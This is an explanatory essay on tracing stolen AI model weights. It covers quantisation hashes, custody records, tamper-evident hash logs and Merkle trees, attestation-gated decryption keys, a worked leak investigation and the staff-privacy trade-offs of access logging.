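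A developer might identify some quantised copies of its model by quantising the model with popular software and keeping a list of the resulting hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) suggests that this would miss others. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to reproduce the files exactly from the originals. The missing details included how the quantisation program was compiled, which can affect rounding.

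Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight quantised files from four of the collections. After they supplied two details missing from the model pages, seven matched the published files bit for bit. But they had to use the publisher's calibration data, which identifies the weights that matter most, because recalculating it gave a different result. A developer could therefore use its list to catch a thief who used standard settings, but would probably miss one who made new calibration data.

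### The record behind a mark

Tracing a marked copy requires a custody record with an entry for every copy the developer makes. Each entry needs to list the copy's mark and hash, its holder, who approved it, and the time. The developer should also record when it deletes a copy. Otherwise, an investigator can't rule out a leak from an old disk.

A custody record is easier to maintain when there are few copies of the weights, as RAND advises, but ordinary inference systems make many. Kliukovkin explains that KServe usually downloads the weights again each time a server program starts. In his tests, keeping a copy on the machine cut the wait for a 140 GB model from 40.7 minutes to 11.7 seconds. The weights can then remain on the machine after the program stops, so the custody record has to include these stored copies.

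### Logs that reveal editing

A custody record is poor evidence if the culprit can edit it. A tamper-evident log does not make editing impossible, but it allows others to detect it. The simplest version links each entry to the previous one:

new hash = hash of (new entry + previous hash).

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. An auditor who has kept a recent hash will see that it no longer matches the altered log.

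Checking a long chain entry by entry is slow, so many logs use a tree of hashes instead. In an example from transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a log has four records with the hashes A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F gives G, and hashing C and G gives the top hash, H. Suppose an auditor has H and wants to know whether the third record is in the log. The developer sends the record with F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, hashes D with F to get G, and then hashes C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the log. For a log with a million entries, the developer would need to send only about 20 hashes with the record.

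*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes such a tree, designed for auditors who do not trust the organisation that runs the log. The organisation must be able to prove that an old entry is still there and that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. Their system could record more than 1,750 events a second. Giving 10,000 servers a new watermark every hour would produce about three entries a second.

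Somebody outside the log team has to keep the top hashes, because administrators who control the log and every copy of its top hash can rewrite entries and recalculate the tree without leaving a trace. An intruder who takes over the logging machine can write false entries from then on or stop recording them. The tree protects only entries already in the log, and it can't reveal a copy of the weights that nobody recorded.

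### Keys that open only on approved machines

A developer can avoid unrecorded copies by storing the weights only in encrypted form and logging each use of the decryption key, which is kept on a separate machine called the key server. When an inference server starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, a process called remote attestation. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key to a protected area of the inference server's hardware and logs the time, the machine and the software version.

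Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips release the keys for their encrypted connections only after attestation succeeds. Kliukovkin reports that KServe can now decrypt models inside protected hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from using such hardware at under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

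For tracing, the main benefit is that the log no longer depends on a researcher remembering to fill it in. The most important entries record releases of the key, because a thief can't use an encrypted backup without it. If the approved software also watermarks the weights as soon as it decrypts them, the same entry can link the watermark to the machine.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes keeping weights encrypted at all times, to protect them from insiders and from attackers who have broken into the servers. Current hardware cannot fully guarantee this protection. Researchers have found ways to learn secrets from protected hardware by observing side effects, such as timing, or by physically tampering with it.

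Papers also disagree about how well the hardware protects weights once they are in a chip's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* describes them as protected there, while *CloakLM* (2026) argues that an attacker with access to the memory could still reconstruct the model. The two papers probably assume different attackers, since keeping out other software is easier than keeping out somebody who can examine the chip. Emphasising the gap also strengthens *CloakLM*'s case for its own remedy, which is to scatter the weights around the memory.

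Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is secure. An approved program with a security flaw would pass the check and could then leak the weights. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and often a cloud company.

### From mark 17 to four accounts

Suppose that a model appears on a file-sharing site on 20 September and the developer reads mark 17 in its weights. The custody log has these entries:

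| Time | Event | Holder | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | Copy with mark 17 made | Server 212 | Two named engineers |
| 3 March, 09:14 | Key released for this copy | Server 212, approved software | Automatic, after attestation |
| 12 March, 09:05 | Copy with mark 17 deleted | Server 212 | One named engineer |

Thirty accounts had permission to log in to server 212. According to the access logs, eleven did so during the nine days, and four of those could read the decrypted weights.

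If the records are complete, the found model descends from a copy that existed only on server 212, and somebody copied it from there between 3 and 12 March. The weights may have left the company much later, for example if an employee moved them to another company machine in March and took them home in August.

Investigators would first have to check whether the records are complete. A routine backup of server 212 or the machine that prepared the copy might contain the same mark, which would increase the number of suspects. Investigators would also have to consider routes that involve none of the four accounts, such as a software flaw that let an intruder read the memory without logging in.

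Suppose investigators think there is an 80 per cent chance that the thief used one of four accounts, each equally likely, so each has a 20 per cent probability. Network records show that only one of them sent 2 TB to an outside address on the night of 6 March. If the thief's account had a 50 per cent chance of leaving such a record and an innocent account had a 1 per cent chance, the probability that the thief used this account rises to about 95 per cent.

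That figure applies to the account, not to its owner, because a thief could have used valid credentials, as the attacker in the Fireworks breach did. Investigators would want to know whether the owner's physical security key was used, where the owner was that night, and whether the owner's laptop has traces of the transfer. They would also have to ask if the transfer had a legitimate purpose, because an engineer might have sent the weights to an approved partner who then lost them.

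The accused could argue that the developer changed the entry for mark 17 after the leak. An outside auditor who had kept the log's top hash from March could settle that point, but could not rule out that somebody at the developer had leaked copy 17 to frame its holder.

### Records of a model's whole life

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose extending such records to everything that happens to a model, from preparing its training data to releasing it. At each step, software hashes the inputs and outputs. Protected hardware confirms which programs ran and signs a record of the step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The records go into a tamper-evident log based on Sigstore's.

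Spoczynski and two colleagues, all from Intel, built a prototype and tested it on two language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. The prototype slowed training by less than 8 per cent. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and the prototype relied on protected processors because support for attesting AI chips was still limited. The researchers' threat model also excluded side-channel and physical attacks.

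*Atlas* is meant to reveal tampering, such as poisoned training data, rather than theft. It records steps that change a model or produce a new one, so it would not record a thief copying a checkpoint. These records could still help after a leak by showing when and on which system the stolen checkpoint was made. To find out who took it, a developer would have to record reads and copies as well.

Other projects also focus on a model's origins. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes extending signatures to tamper-proof records about models. IBM has published machine-readable information about its Granite 4.0 models and their training data, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. Customers can use this information to learn what went into a model, but not to find out who holds copies of it.

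Public evidence of custody records inside AI companies is mostly indirect. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that more than one person must approve access to certain weights, and such approvals would normally create records with a name and a time. This doesn't show that either company links those records to marked copies of the weights or lets an outsider hold the hashes of its log.

### Checkpoints, administrators and staff

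A 90-day training run that saves a checkpoint every hour and sends each one to two other places would create 6,480 copies. These copies are easy to log but may be hard to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash models of a terabyte or more at every stage, and proposes using graphics chips and rehashing only the parts that have changed.

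This seems to contradict Kliukovkin's finding that hashing during a download adds almost no time, probably because his download was slow. It moved 140 GB in 40.7 minutes, or about 57 megabytes a second, and a processor can hash much faster than that. Checkpoints may move many times faster inside a data centre, where hashing could slow them down.

If researchers resume training from a marked checkpoint, later checkpoints may inherit its mark, and a leak of any of them would point to the wrong copy. The developer could avoid this by continuing training only from an unmarked original and marking the copies that people take for other purposes. The original would then need the strictest protection, because a leaked copy of it would carry no mark.

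Even with a tamper-evident log, administrators may be able to switch off logging before they copy anything. To reduce this risk, people who can read the weights should not run the log, and a gap in the entries should raise an alarm. Someone also has to read the log, as Google's unread records of Linwei Ding's uploads showed. The log needs protection too, since a list of every copy and everyone who can open it would be very useful to a thief.

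The records also put employees under surveillance. In the example, at least three of the four account holders did nothing wrong, yet investigators may want to search their laptops and ask where they were on a particular night. A developer can limit the intrusion by logging only access to weights and by requiring two people to approve a search of the logs.

Deleting logs early would better protect staff privacy but weaken an investigation. If the developer in the example kept detailed access logs for only 90 days, the March logs would have been gone by mid-June, three months before the model appeared. The custody entries contain much less personal information, so the developer could reasonably keep them for years. From those entries alone, it could still trace mark 17 to server 212, but not to the four accounts.
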